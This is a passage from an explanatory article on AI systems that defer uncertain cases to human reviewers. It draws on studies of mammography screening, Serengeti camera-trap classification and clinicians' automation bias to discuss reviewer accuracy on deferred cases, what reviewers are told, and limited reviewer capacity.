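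AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study of 31,301 women that went further. No radiologist looked at the mammograms that the AI classified as low-risk, and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. The study's abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, reports that the workload was 63.6 percent lower and that detected cancers rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But radiologists also called back 14.8 percent more women for further tests, and the study could not show that the increase was acceptably small. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the cost of a false alarm, which the simple rule with one value of C leaves out. An operator can include it by giving each kind of error its own cost.

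Thresholds for these systems may not carry over to new hospitals. When Google's mammography AI ran at 12 sites in England's National Health Service, the threshold had to be recalibrated because the cases differed from earlier ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

### Reviewers who find the same cases hard

A reviewer who is right on 95 percent of all cases may do much worse on the deferred ones. Zellinger and Thomson call this "accuracy drag". In the coin example, suppose a reviewer is right on every easy coin and on 80 percent of the hard ones, an average of 90 percent. An operator who used the average would defer all answers from step 80 onward. But even on hard coins, this reviewer is only 18 percentage points more accurate than the system, and a review is worthwhile only if it adds at least 20 points. The operator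 should therefore not defer any of these answers.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found a large drop of this kind. Their AI looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and deferred about 1 percent of them. It was 97.8 percent accurate on the photographs it kept and 57.7 percent accurate on those it deferred, so its confidence was a very good guide to which photographs it was more likely to get wrong.

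Individual volunteers had labeled ordinary photographs from this project with 96 percent accuracy. Bondi and colleagues then recruited 198 people online to judge 80 of the deferred photographs. Without any information from the AI, the recruits were right only 58.4 percent of the time. They were also less accurate on the photographs that the AI had misclassified. In the conditions that didn't show the AI's prediction, they were right on 50.5 percent of these, which is no better than guessing, and on 66.3 percent of the photographs that the AI had classified correctly.

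The 80 photographs included more AI errors than a typical set of deferred ones. If we adjust for this, the participants would be right about 60 percent of the time on typical deferred photographs, barely more often than the AI. With the costs used above, paying them to review these cases would not be worth the money. Experienced volunteers might do better, but the operator would have to test them on deferred cases to find out.

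If several reviewers are available, it also matters which reviewer gets each case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this using real human labels for small photographs. It added noise to the labels so that each of three simulated experts knew only some of the categories. The method learned to send photographs to suitable experts, and their answers were substantially more accurate than those obtained with a rule that deferred whenever confidence was below 0.5 and picked an expert at random.

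### What to tell the reviewer

Bondi and colleagues also varied what people learned about the AI. Participants who saw only a message that the AI had deferred were right 61.9 percent of the time, 3.5 points more often than those who saw no message. They may have expected a hard case and looked more carefully. Seeing the AI's prediction did more harm than good, raising accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right and lowering it by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

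A similar message had a worse effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to decide how to treat patients with acute breathing failure, who were described in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them, and an AI gave a score for each condition. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". The table gives the results for the conditions where the AI was wrong or deferred.

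| What clinicians saw | Treatment decisions right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's wrong score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores prevented the additional unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without any AI. This increase was statistically significant. Overall accuracy was also lower than without AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Some clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not. The scores they saw for the other conditions may also have drawn their attention to those conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the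 study was too small to test this difference properly.

Reviewers were not told in either experiment that the system had taken a long time on a case. Telling them could make them more careful, or it could suggest that there is nothing to find. Until this is tested, an operator could show the system's answer only after the reviewer has made an initial judgment. The operator should also measure h(t) with the same screen and message that reviewers will see in practice, because accuracy from earlier records may not apply.

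### When reviewers are scarce

The cost rule may select more cases than the reviewers can handle. Suppose it selects 21 percent of cases, as in the coin example, but the reviewer has time for only 2 percent. The operator should then send the cases that would benefit most from review, which are the slowest ones. This moves the cut-off from step 42 to about step 100, where a(t) is 0.68. The shortage of reviewers has the same effect on the cut-off as raising the cost of a review from 2 to 2.7.

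Bondi and colleagues capped the share of photographs their system could defer. Within that cap, they chose the range of confidence scores to defer that maximized the expected accuracy of the AI and the human together. If the system deferred 1 percent of photographs, people would review about 1,000 a month instead of 109,000, which would take about 3 hours instead of 302.

A fixed cut-off makes poor use of reviewers if their workload varies. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes a system that takes the current queue into account when deciding whether to defer. It learns its policy while in use, from human feedback that arrives late and covers only the cases it deferred. An operator with a simple time cut-off can also adjust for workload by raising the cut-off when the queue is long and lowering it when reviewers are idle.
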